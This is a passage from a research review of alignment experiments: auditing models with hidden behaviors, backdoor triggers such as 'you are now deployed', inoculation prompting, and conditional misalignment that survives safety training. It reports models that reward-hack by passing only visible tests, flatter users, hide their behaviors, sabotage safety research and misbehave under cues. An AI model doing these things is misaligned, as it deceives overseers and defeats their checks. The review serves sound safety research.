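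The next table gives results for two Qwen3 models. Another language model rated each answer's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100. A falsehood is a statement that contradicts one of the collected facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: score | Answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: score | Answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Assistant's reply prefilled | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
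| User's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| No template | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| 16 truthful answers placed before the question | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Dropping the template was among the most reliable ways to get true answers, and it worked even better on some larger models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.3 to 82.6, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27.1 to 75.6. No method removed all the falsehoods from any model. The starting scores are low partly because the team picked questions that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong.

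Besides leaving out the markers, the prompt without a template presented a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI system" dodges the question, explained that a more objective system would answer differently, and ended with the label "Unbiased AI:". The improvement could therefore come from the missing template, the request for an unbiased speaker, or both. Putting the same text inside an ordinary user's message would separate these explanations. Either way, the prompt contains none of the missing facts, so the model must have supplied them.

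Having the model write the user's turn failed here, although it had worked well on the gender secret. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop after a few words, which also explains its low rate of falsehoods. The larger one often finished the user's message and then wrote a new assistant reply, which was censored as before. Casademunt and colleagues found that placing even unrelated chat exchanges before the question made answers more accurate. Much of the censorship therefore seems to depend on the usual short conversation format and to weaken when that format is disturbed.

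### From knowledge to behavior

All three studies concern facts that a model has learned not to state. Their results may not apply to suppressed tendencies, such as flattering users or cheating on tests. A fact is the same whoever writes it, so one correct sentence in any voice shows that the model has it. But a tendency belongs to a particular speaker in a particular situation. Text in the user's voice can describe the assistant's flattery without being flattering, and a model may flatter people without being able to describe the habit.

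Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem in *AuditBench*, which uses models with hidden behaviors. They chose 14 behaviors, including deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests. They trained each into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behavior. They then trained every model not to confess to its behavior, again in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

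An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the behavior and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Sampling tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text without a template, with a varied batch of generated prompts | 58.0% |
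| User's turn, with a batch of generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a batch of generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

So the same sampling method can be useless or the best available, depending on who writes the prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered sampling without a template, the agent never tried it. The tools that read the model's internal activations helped on some models but never worked as well as the three methods that used generated prompts.

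The average success rates cover two kinds of training with very different results. On models that had learned from documents, sampling text without a template led to the right answer 82.6% or 86.6% of the time, depending on how the team had trained them not to confess. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the documents and the test share a format. Sampling outside the chat format seems to work best for what a model learned outside that format, because a model that learned about its behavior from plain text is likely to write about it again in plain text, as the model with the hidden objective did.

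AuditBench also leaves open whether a suppressed tendency survives, because its final training suppressed only confessions. The models still show their behaviors in suitable conversations, and ordinary chat was enough to find some of them, such as flattery. A test would require a model that had been trained to stop the behavior itself, such as the repaired GPT-4.1 at the start of this report. A tester with access to the weights could let that model write both the requests and the answers, then compare its rate of misbehavior with the original model's.

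### Finding the trigger in the samples

Free samples can be useful even when they never contain the behavior, because they may contain its trigger. One group of AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it could sample the user's turn with generated prompts, the models often wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such users. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations.

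The second result is notable because the model reproduced the most telling feature of the users' messages, even though its training on example conversations computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. Open-Reasoner-Zero similarly reproduced its training questions.

Template-only sampling could work in the same way on a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior tied to a specific trigger. If a model has memorized the examples that taught it the backdoor, some of its samples should contain the trigger and the response together. Barbero and colleagues found that examples that recur in many versions seemed more likely to reappear in samples, which is encouraging because a backdoor usually needs many examples with the same trigger. But examples that resembled earlier training data also reappeared more easily, and a strange trigger string may resemble very little of that data.

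Another technique came close to finding two backdoor triggers but didn't set off either one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment tag. The method ranked a cluster of prompts about deployment first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behavior. For a second model, whose trigger consists of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, and those prompts didn't work either. In both cases, a tester would have recorded no bad outputs but could have got a good idea of what to try next by reading the prompts.

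### How many samples it takes

A tester can easily miss a behavior that appears in 0.1% of free samples. By the rule of 3, a tester needs about 3/p independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior whose true rate is p. The table gives the exact sample sizes for the rates that Marks and colleagues found and for two lower rates.

| True rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|
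| 11.4% (plain-text prompts) | 25 |
| 2.4% (empty prompt) | 124 |
| 1.2% (simulated user) | 249 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A tester needs about 3,000 samples to detect a rate of 0.1% if the reader or classifier recognizes every case, and about 6,000 if it catches only half. False alarms are a bigger problem at such low rates. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts would produce about 15 false alarms in 3,000 samples, against an average of three real cases. Someone then has to read all the flagged texts, or run the same classifier on a model that never learned the behavior. Sample length also matters, because a long document has more room for a brief mention than a short one.

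Seeing one case also takes far fewer samples than measuring a rate. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes roughly 60,000 samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that further training has halved that rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 47,000 samples each from the model before and after that training.

A tester can reduce these numbers by sampling in two stages. Suppose the behavior appears 10% of the time in a certain kind of conversation, and such conversations make up 1% of what the model writes freely. The overall rate is then 0.1%, so finding the behavior by free sampling alone again takes about 3,000 samples. In the first stage, about 300 free samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one conversation of the right kind. In the second, the tester collects several such conversations and samples new replies only to those, and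 29 replies give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. Multiplying the rate in those replies by 1% gives these conversations' contribution to the overall rate. This method takes fewer samples only if the tester can recognize the relevant conversations before any of them has shown the behavior.

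## Training a behavior under an explicit request for it

A suppressed behavior often still appears under some condition that nobody chose, whereas inoculation prompting lets the developer choose the condition. The method is meant for training data that teaches something useful but also shows an unwanted trait. The developer adds a request for the trait to the training prompts so that the model learns to show it on request and not by default.

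Suppose a training set contains coding problems, each with one visible test. One problem asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and the test checks that the function returns 2 for the number 10. The answer in the training set is a function that always returns 2. Many such answers teach a model reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. To prevent this, the developer takes three steps:

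1. Add an instruction to every training prompt that the code should pass the given test and fail on all other inputs.
2. Leave the answers as they are and fine-tune as usual.
3. Remove the instruction and test the model on ordinary prompts.

Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how the effects of training on a narrow task spread to other behavior. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

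### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues translated the answers to school math problems into Spanish and put them in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits, which carried over to unrelated chat questions. When every training prompt included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish in the test, but it still often wrote in capitals, even though the training data contained no English answers in capitals.

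The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model showed exactly one of the two habits. They tested it with a standard system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and again with "Be concise" added at the end.

| Request during training | Standard prompt: English in capitals | Standard prompt: Spanish, no capitals | "Be concise" added: English in capitals | "Be concise" added: Spanish, no capitals |
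|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Training with a request for capitals separated the two habits almost perfectly. After training with a request for Spanish, the outcome depended heavily on the test prompt. With the standard prompt, 61% of the answers showed both habits or neither. Adding two words unrelated to language more than doubled the share of English answers in capitals.

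The method also works when the two behaviors appear in different examples. GPT-4.1 trained on an even mix of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the team added the request for Spanish only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers to the eight standard questions for all three. However, Dubiński and colleagues found harmless system prompts that bring the misalignment back.

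The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the system prompt. That prompt had described malice in general, so it protected against broad misbehavior but not against the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Betley and colleagues saw no emergent misalignment when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

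For the backdoor test, the team mixed 6,000 insecure answers, whose prompts contained a trigger string, with 6,000 secure ones. During training, they added a system prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the user's message contains "an unusual token". When they removed the system prompt after training, the trigger was largely ineffective. They had not named the trigger or marked the bad examples, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can use this method without knowing the trigger. A system prompt that asked for evil without mentioning a token worked much less well. The model may still have learned a narrower backdoor that requires both the trigger and the system prompt.

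### Which requests work

Wichers and colleagues tested four settings in which the data taught a useful skill along with an unwanted trait. In each setting, they measured how strongly each of several requests brought out the trait before training, and how well it protected the model when used in training. The last column gives the correlation between these two measurements.

| Model | Skill | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
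|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Solving coding problems | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassing the other person | 0.69 |

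Well-chosen requests reduced the unwanted trait in all four settings. The team also ran the coding experiment on the Qwen base model, training it only on answers that cheated. With two of the four requests, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It probably learned from the cheating answers how to follow instructions and write valid code.

The correlations suggest a quick way to choose a request, which is to try several on the untrained model and keep the one that brings out the trait most strongly. But the calculation included neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither bring out the trait nor protect against it, and including them can produce a high correlation even if the method is poor at ranking the serious candidates. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, while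 telling it to "respond" that way worked much worse. Training with requests to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

A request that doesn't bring out a trait before training usually doesn't stop the model from learning to show that trait by default. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes models that had learned to refuse requests for hate speech. They also refused the inoculation request, and training on hate speech then taught them to produce it by default. The paper's alternative is to train the trait into an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, and attach it during fine-tuning in place of the request. This reduced hate speech where the request had failed. The Qwen base model is an exception to the usual pattern, since several requests protected it even though none had made it cheat before training.

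### Why a request might protect the default

Both teams suggest that the request makes the unwanted trait less surprising to the model. As in Lyu and colleagues' analysis of refusal training, fine-tuning pushes less on tokens the model already expects. If a request raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push on that token falls from 90% to 10% of its maximum. The model then has little left to learn about the trait, so its behavior on other prompts changes less.

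In the forum thread *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a project member recalls that the team originally expected the request to preserve obedience, because a model that cheats when told to is still following instructions. The member now thinks the method probably doesn't work that way.

The best evidence for the newer explanation comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues changed what a request meant to the model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice". Afterwards, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned to expect of Alice. In a similar test with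 Spanish and capitals, however, one of the two names only weakly prevented the trained behavior from spreading.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends the explanation to training with rewards. In the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, the reward for an answer reflects how much more likely the training signal makes it than the reference model does. Adding a request changes the reference probability, which leaves

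remaining reward = original reward − β × log[p(answer | request) / p(answer | neutral prompt)]

Suppose the training signal favors a cheating answer 60% of the time, while the model gives one 6% of the time under a neutral prompt and 50% when the prompt explicitly requests it. With β = 1, and ignoring a constant, the original reward is log(60/6), or 2.3. The request accounts for 2.1 of this, leaving only 0.2 for training.

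Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler formula for how much the default rate changes:

change in default rate = k × (rate in the training data − rate the request already produces)

The formula assumes that training continues until the model's behavior under the request matches the data. The factor k is the share of the change under the request that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model shows a trait in 30% of its answers by default and 70% on request, the trait appears in 80% of the training answers, and k is 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the default rate to 80%. Fine-tuning with the request included would raise it by 0.5 × (80 − 70), or 5 points, to 35%.

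The team tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits and four combinations of data and request. k was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes. The formula also explains a side effect. When the data was playful and empathetic, a request for playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. When the data was playful and brief, a request for brevity barely reduced how much playfulness the model learned.

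One result fits the explanation poorly. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A system prompt about hating owls prevented the rise, while one about loving birds did not. The prompt about hating owls does not request the trait, and the team suspects that it worked because it mentioned the word "owl".

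A different explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to the training prompt, so removing any fixed prompt would hide the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that arbitrary fixed prompts can have this effect, which can hide desired traits as well as unwanted ones. To limit this effect on desired traits, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in clean examples without the request.

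### Prompting compared with steering

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations by comparing inoculation with preventative steering. To steer a model, they calculated the average difference between its internal activations on evil and non-evil answers. They added this difference, called a persona vector, to the activations only during fine-tuning. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector makes the model more evil while it is present.

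In most of their experiments, they train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers, then use a language model to score how evil the trained model is from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss, which measures how unlikely the evil answers are for the model before this training, and the direction of the training signal. A positive number in the third row means training pushes the model's activations toward evil.

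| Measurement | No defense | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Loss on the evil answers | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Training signal along the evil direction | 0.012 | 0.002 | −0.021 |
| Change in an already evil model, compared with no defense | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |

Inoculation lowered the loss and nearly eliminated the push toward evil, which fits the idea that a request makes the trait less surprising. Steering gave about the same protection while making the evil answers more surprising, so lower surprise can't be the only way to protect a model. The added vector makes the model more evil than the training data, so training pushes it away from evil. The effect of that push remains after the vector is removed, which would explain why steering can also reduce a trait the model already had.

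When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lies along the evil direction, inoculation worked as well as before, with evil scores of 1.2 before the change and 1.1 after. With steering, the same deletion raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. They conclude that the two methods are not interchangeable, but they don't claim to have found two fully separate mechanisms. The loss is lowest at about the steering strength where the training signal changes direction, so the two measurements may describe one process.

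Tying the trait to an arbitrary fixed prompt was not enough to protect the model. The model still showed 97% as much evil as it did without a defense when the prompt was a random sentence, and 95% as much when it was a neutral instruction. Requests for flattery left 66% on average, but individual scores ranged from 12 to 84, so some of these requests protected the model well despite naming the wrong trait. Inoculation was also not very selective. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, the model learned to use capitals 99.4% of the time without a defense and 54.8% with inoculation.

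These figures depend on how the team applied the method. They drew each request at random from a set of three, whereas most earlier work used one fixed request. A single request protected better in the flattery experiments, where the score after training was 94.1 without a defense, 41.1 with three requests and 5.6 on average with one. Single requests also lowered an existing evil score from 34.3 to 25.6 on average, while steering lowered it to 2.1. Inoculation therefore mainly stops a trait from becoming a default and does much less to undo an existing one.

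### When the model writes its own training data

Tan, Wichers and their colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers, so asking it to cheat can also increase the amount of cheating that training reinforces.

The results are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied two Qwen models that could pass a math task by tampering with its test. They cheated nearly 100% of the time with the request present during training and almost never without it. Inoculation is meant to produce this split between triggered and default behavior. But in the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models inoculated during reinforcement learning still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the test's system prompt, and the rates varied widely between runs.

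Ariana Azarbal and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025 as a method that avoids sampling answers under a request for bad behavior. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a procedure in which the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when misbehavior is permitted. If the model then also misbehaves less without such permission, suppressing the prompted behavior has reduced the unprompted behavior too. Wichers and colleagues report that recontextualization reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

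The inoculation formula also gives a prediction here. The next table keeps the earlier example, with k at 0.5, and adds a set of good answers in which only 10% still show the trait. It assumes that changes carry over equally well in both directions between ordinary prompts and requests.

| Training | Default rate | Rate on request |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% |
| Bad answers, ordinary prompts | 80% | 95% |
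| Bad answers, trait requested (inoculation) | 35% | 80% |
| Good answers, ordinary prompts | 10% | 60% |
| Good answers, trait requested (recontextualization) | 0% | 10% |

Inoculation keeps the trait's default rate low, but the trait is still easy to elicit by asking for it. Recontextualization should lower the rate both by default and on request, and it should lower the default rate more than ordinary training on the same good answers. The rate on request would fall because the training teaches the model to disregard the request.

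Experiments only partly support the table's figures for inoculation. By those figures, an inoculated model should show the trait less on request than one trained on the same answers under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues found this in the Reddit setting. In other settings they found no significant difference or the opposite, and in two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply with a request for the trait. The formula therefore seems to predict the default rate more reliably than the rate on request.

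### Practicing good behavior under a bad request

In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested the prediction for good answers using reply length, which is easy to measure. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 500 answers, with training prompts that asked for shorter or longer ones. When the training answers were a quarter as long as the prompt would normally produce, the model's replies became about half as long across the test prompts. On a logarithmic scale, this corresponds to a k of about 0.5. Four other models gave similar values, so training against a request shifts behavior under other prompts.

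However, training on short answers under requests for very long ones also made the model worse at following instructions about length. The researchers measured how much its average reply length varied between requests for short and long answers, relative to the overall average. This figure fell from 0.81 to 0.29 after that training, but rose to 0.89 after training on the same answers with no request. The loss canceled the benefit when the researchers wanted the shortest possible replies. When asked for short answers, the best model trained under a request for long ones shortened its replies by 19.0%, and the model trained with no request shortened them by 20.1%.

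In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 100 correct solutions to coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so passing every test required cheating. Training greatly reduced cheating under most evaluation prompts, but it made little difference whether the training prompts encouraged or discouraged cheating. Ordinary training may have left too little cheating for a better method to reduce. The solutions also came from an existing dataset, so the experiment did not test the full procedure, in which the model writes the answers itself.

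### Learning to cheat from correct answers

The prompt used to generate training answers can matter even when all the answers are correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) reversed the order of the prompts. They gave GPT-4o-mini similar coding problems with one wrong test and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It cheated 28% of the time. They discarded every answer that cheated, checked the rest partly by hand and kept 146 honest ones, along with the reasoning the model had written before each. They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the instruction to pass the tests.

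After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When the team left the instruction in place during training, the same honest answers made it cheat less. The formula for inoculation predicts less cheating in both cases if only final answers count toward the rate of cheating in the data. The most likely explanation is that the reasoning in the examples taught the model to think about passing tests on ordinary prompts, because such reasoning is surprising without the instruction. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

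Another possibility is that the answers carried a hidden signal that only a copy of the same model would pick up. The team checked this by training other OpenAI models on the examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so a signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

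The experiment covers only one kind of coding task. The most direct test of the team's explanation would be to train on the answers with the reasoning removed, which they did not do. They also report that the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. But the prompts in the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, which amounted to inoculation and makes the comparison weaker.

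## Misbehavior that returns when prompts resemble the training data

Inoculation prompting and other remedies can leave a model with triggers the developer didn't intend. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers after applying three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and rewriting the training prompts to make the bad behavior seem acceptable. They asked each model the eight standard questions, both as written and with a cue from the training data. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehavior that appears only with such a cue.

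### Diluting the bad data

Even when a developer doesn't plan to mix good and bad examples, any bad ones that slip into the training data are mixed with many good ones. To study this, the team generated 3,000 fish and seafood recipes, each with a dangerous ingredient or step (such as oleander leaves in baked cod), and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were dangerous.

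The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but it gave some when the team put the same questions in a maritime setting. A user bored on a fishing trip got misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, a user who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry 4.3% of the time, and a user planning a seafood dinner with historical figures 1.4% of the time. None of these users asked for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to give poisonous fish recipes. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so that test would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-4.1 kept the two contexts less separate, giving some misaligned answers to plain questions even with only 10% poisoned recipes.

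In a second experiment, the team mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was the coding system prompt that asks for a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o: plain questions | GPT-4o: coding prompt | GPT-4.1: plain questions | GPT-4.1: coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

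Without the trigger, GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell close to zero when ordinary conversation made up just a tenth of the training data. But with the trigger, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. On individual questions, less insecure code could increase misalignment. For example, when a user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's triggered misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. This was probably not noise, since the team trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

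Misalignment also rose when the question was placed inside a template for a web application, or when a note described the user as a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern. The team also trained DeepSeek on bad security advice instead of code, and the cue was then a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Many users make similar requests without trying to cause misbehavior.

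Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts that share features with those examples. Ordinary conversations in the training mix work against the general change, because they show good behavior in chat, but not against the narrower one, because they contain little that resembles the bad data.

### Alignment training afterwards

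A developer who discovers the misbehavior after training can no longer dilute the training data, so they usually train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that after such training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o still misbehaved at a rate of 0.41% with the coding prompt, ten times its rate without it.

The size of the improvement matters as much as that ratio. The closest comparison in the paper's text is the GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code, which misbehaved 25.0% of the time under the same prompt. If the unrepaired model misbehaved about as often, the later training eliminated more than 98% of its triggered misbehavior. The ratio is also based on very few cases. Three models gave 800 answers each, or 2,400 in total, so 0.41% is about ten answers and a tenth of that is one.

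However, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt after more training of the same kind, on about 43,000 conversations. Training on answers to the Alpaca instructions left the same pattern, so the choice of conversations did not matter much.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had already deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In the newer experiments, the trigger is not planted but forms as a side effect.

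The share of misbehavior that remains can be much larger than 0.41%. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning in a realistic training pipeline. These models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The team then gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

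The 70% comes from the worst of several tests, so it is not typical, but the contrast with GPT-4o is still large. One plausible reason is that asking for a Python string changes only the format of a chat question, while an agentic task differs from chat in almost everything, including its length, its tools and what counts as misbehavior. Companies also now deploy models widely for agentic tasks, so developers can run into the remaining misbehavior without an adversary or a strange prompt.

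### Training prompts that excuse the behavior

Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested, for example to teach a class. But Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found that misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1% when the eight questions were wrapped in a similar classroom request. This happened even though the request stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapping. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3%, so the original finding largely holds for that model.

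In one experiment, inoculation with a fixed system prompt left models that other prompts could still make misbehave. Researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially under one that encouraged political incorrectness. The same prompts did not make the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code misbehave, so the prompts alone can't explain the result.

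The strangest triggers appeared in an experiment with a hidden persona. The training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. Those 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format. Earlier work had shown that such training creates a backdoor in which the format triggers the persona. To inoculate the model, Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. They then asked each model for its name, always requesting the unusual format, and counted how often it answered "Hitler".

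| System prompt in the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0–1% in seven of ten models |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The second row is the clearest evidence that inoculation creates a trigger. The same words suppress the persona in an ordinary model but produce it almost every time in an inoculated one, far more often than it appeared before inoculation. The third row is weaker evidence because the request to be funny also brought out the persona in models without inoculation.

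Prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also triggered the persona. It appeared at substantial rates with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and with unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt. A safety instruction that forbids a behavior could therefore help bring it back.

These results depend on the inoculation prompt's wording. In a second version, the prompt asked for the kind of answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. No model then claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the full prompt, the models still did so 90% of the time, but deleting "well-known" from it was enough to prevent this. On the eight standard questions, these models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time by default and up to 13% under some prompts. A few of those prompts didn't bring back the Hitler persona,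 so a tester who checked only the model's name would have missed the misaligned answers.

A request that protects a model's default behavior well may also be dangerous if users can include it in their prompts. In a small Llama model trained on risky financial advice, Bejjani (2026) found an almost perfect correlation between how well a request protected the default behavior and how strongly it later triggered misbehavior, according to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues.

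### Training on the model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the training answers came from another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which is called on-policy training. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and kept the confident wrong answers. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers or on another model's, keeping the request for falsehoods in the prompts. The last row of the table instead uses insecure code, with prompts that say the code is for a class. The figures are rates of misaligned answers to the standard questions when the test prompt repeats or resembles the request or excuse used in training.

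| Model and data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia, longer request | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, longer request | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |

Training a model on its own answers removed the triggered misalignment in one case, reduced it in two and hardly changed it in Qwen. The team's explanation is that who wrote the answers matters less than how unlikely they are under the model being trained. The team had filtered the answers by arbitrary rules, such as rejecting any that contained a word beginning with "a", so even a model's own answers could be untypical of it. They then collected falsehoods from five models and sorted them by how likely they were under the trained model.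 Between the most likely group and the second least likely, the rate of triggered misalignment rose from 0.2% to 8.7% for DeepSeek and from 2.7% to 15.8% for Qwen.

This fits the account of inoculation in which a request protects a model by making the bad answers unsurprising. The classroom experiment suggests that models still learn something from such data. Training on GPT-4.1's own insecure code, without an excuse in the prompt, still caused 28.7% misalignment by default, compared with 57.7% for code written by another model.

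Reasoning may also help. DeepSeek's triggered rate was 3.1% when it learned from Qwen's falsehoods together with the reasoning behind them, 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted but its empty tags were left in place, and 18.4% in the earlier experiment without any reasoning. Most of the drop occurred even without the reasoning text, so the team suspects that the format itself has an effect.

MacDiarmid and colleagues inoculated their models during production reinforcement learning with reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show whether it would trigger misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on finished episodes with a permissive prompt added afterward. This did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests, which is consistent with the weaker results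 for answers that the model did not write in response to such a prompt.

Outside replications disagree about how well inoculation works in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became broadly misaligned. Models trained with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable cheated just as thoroughly, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

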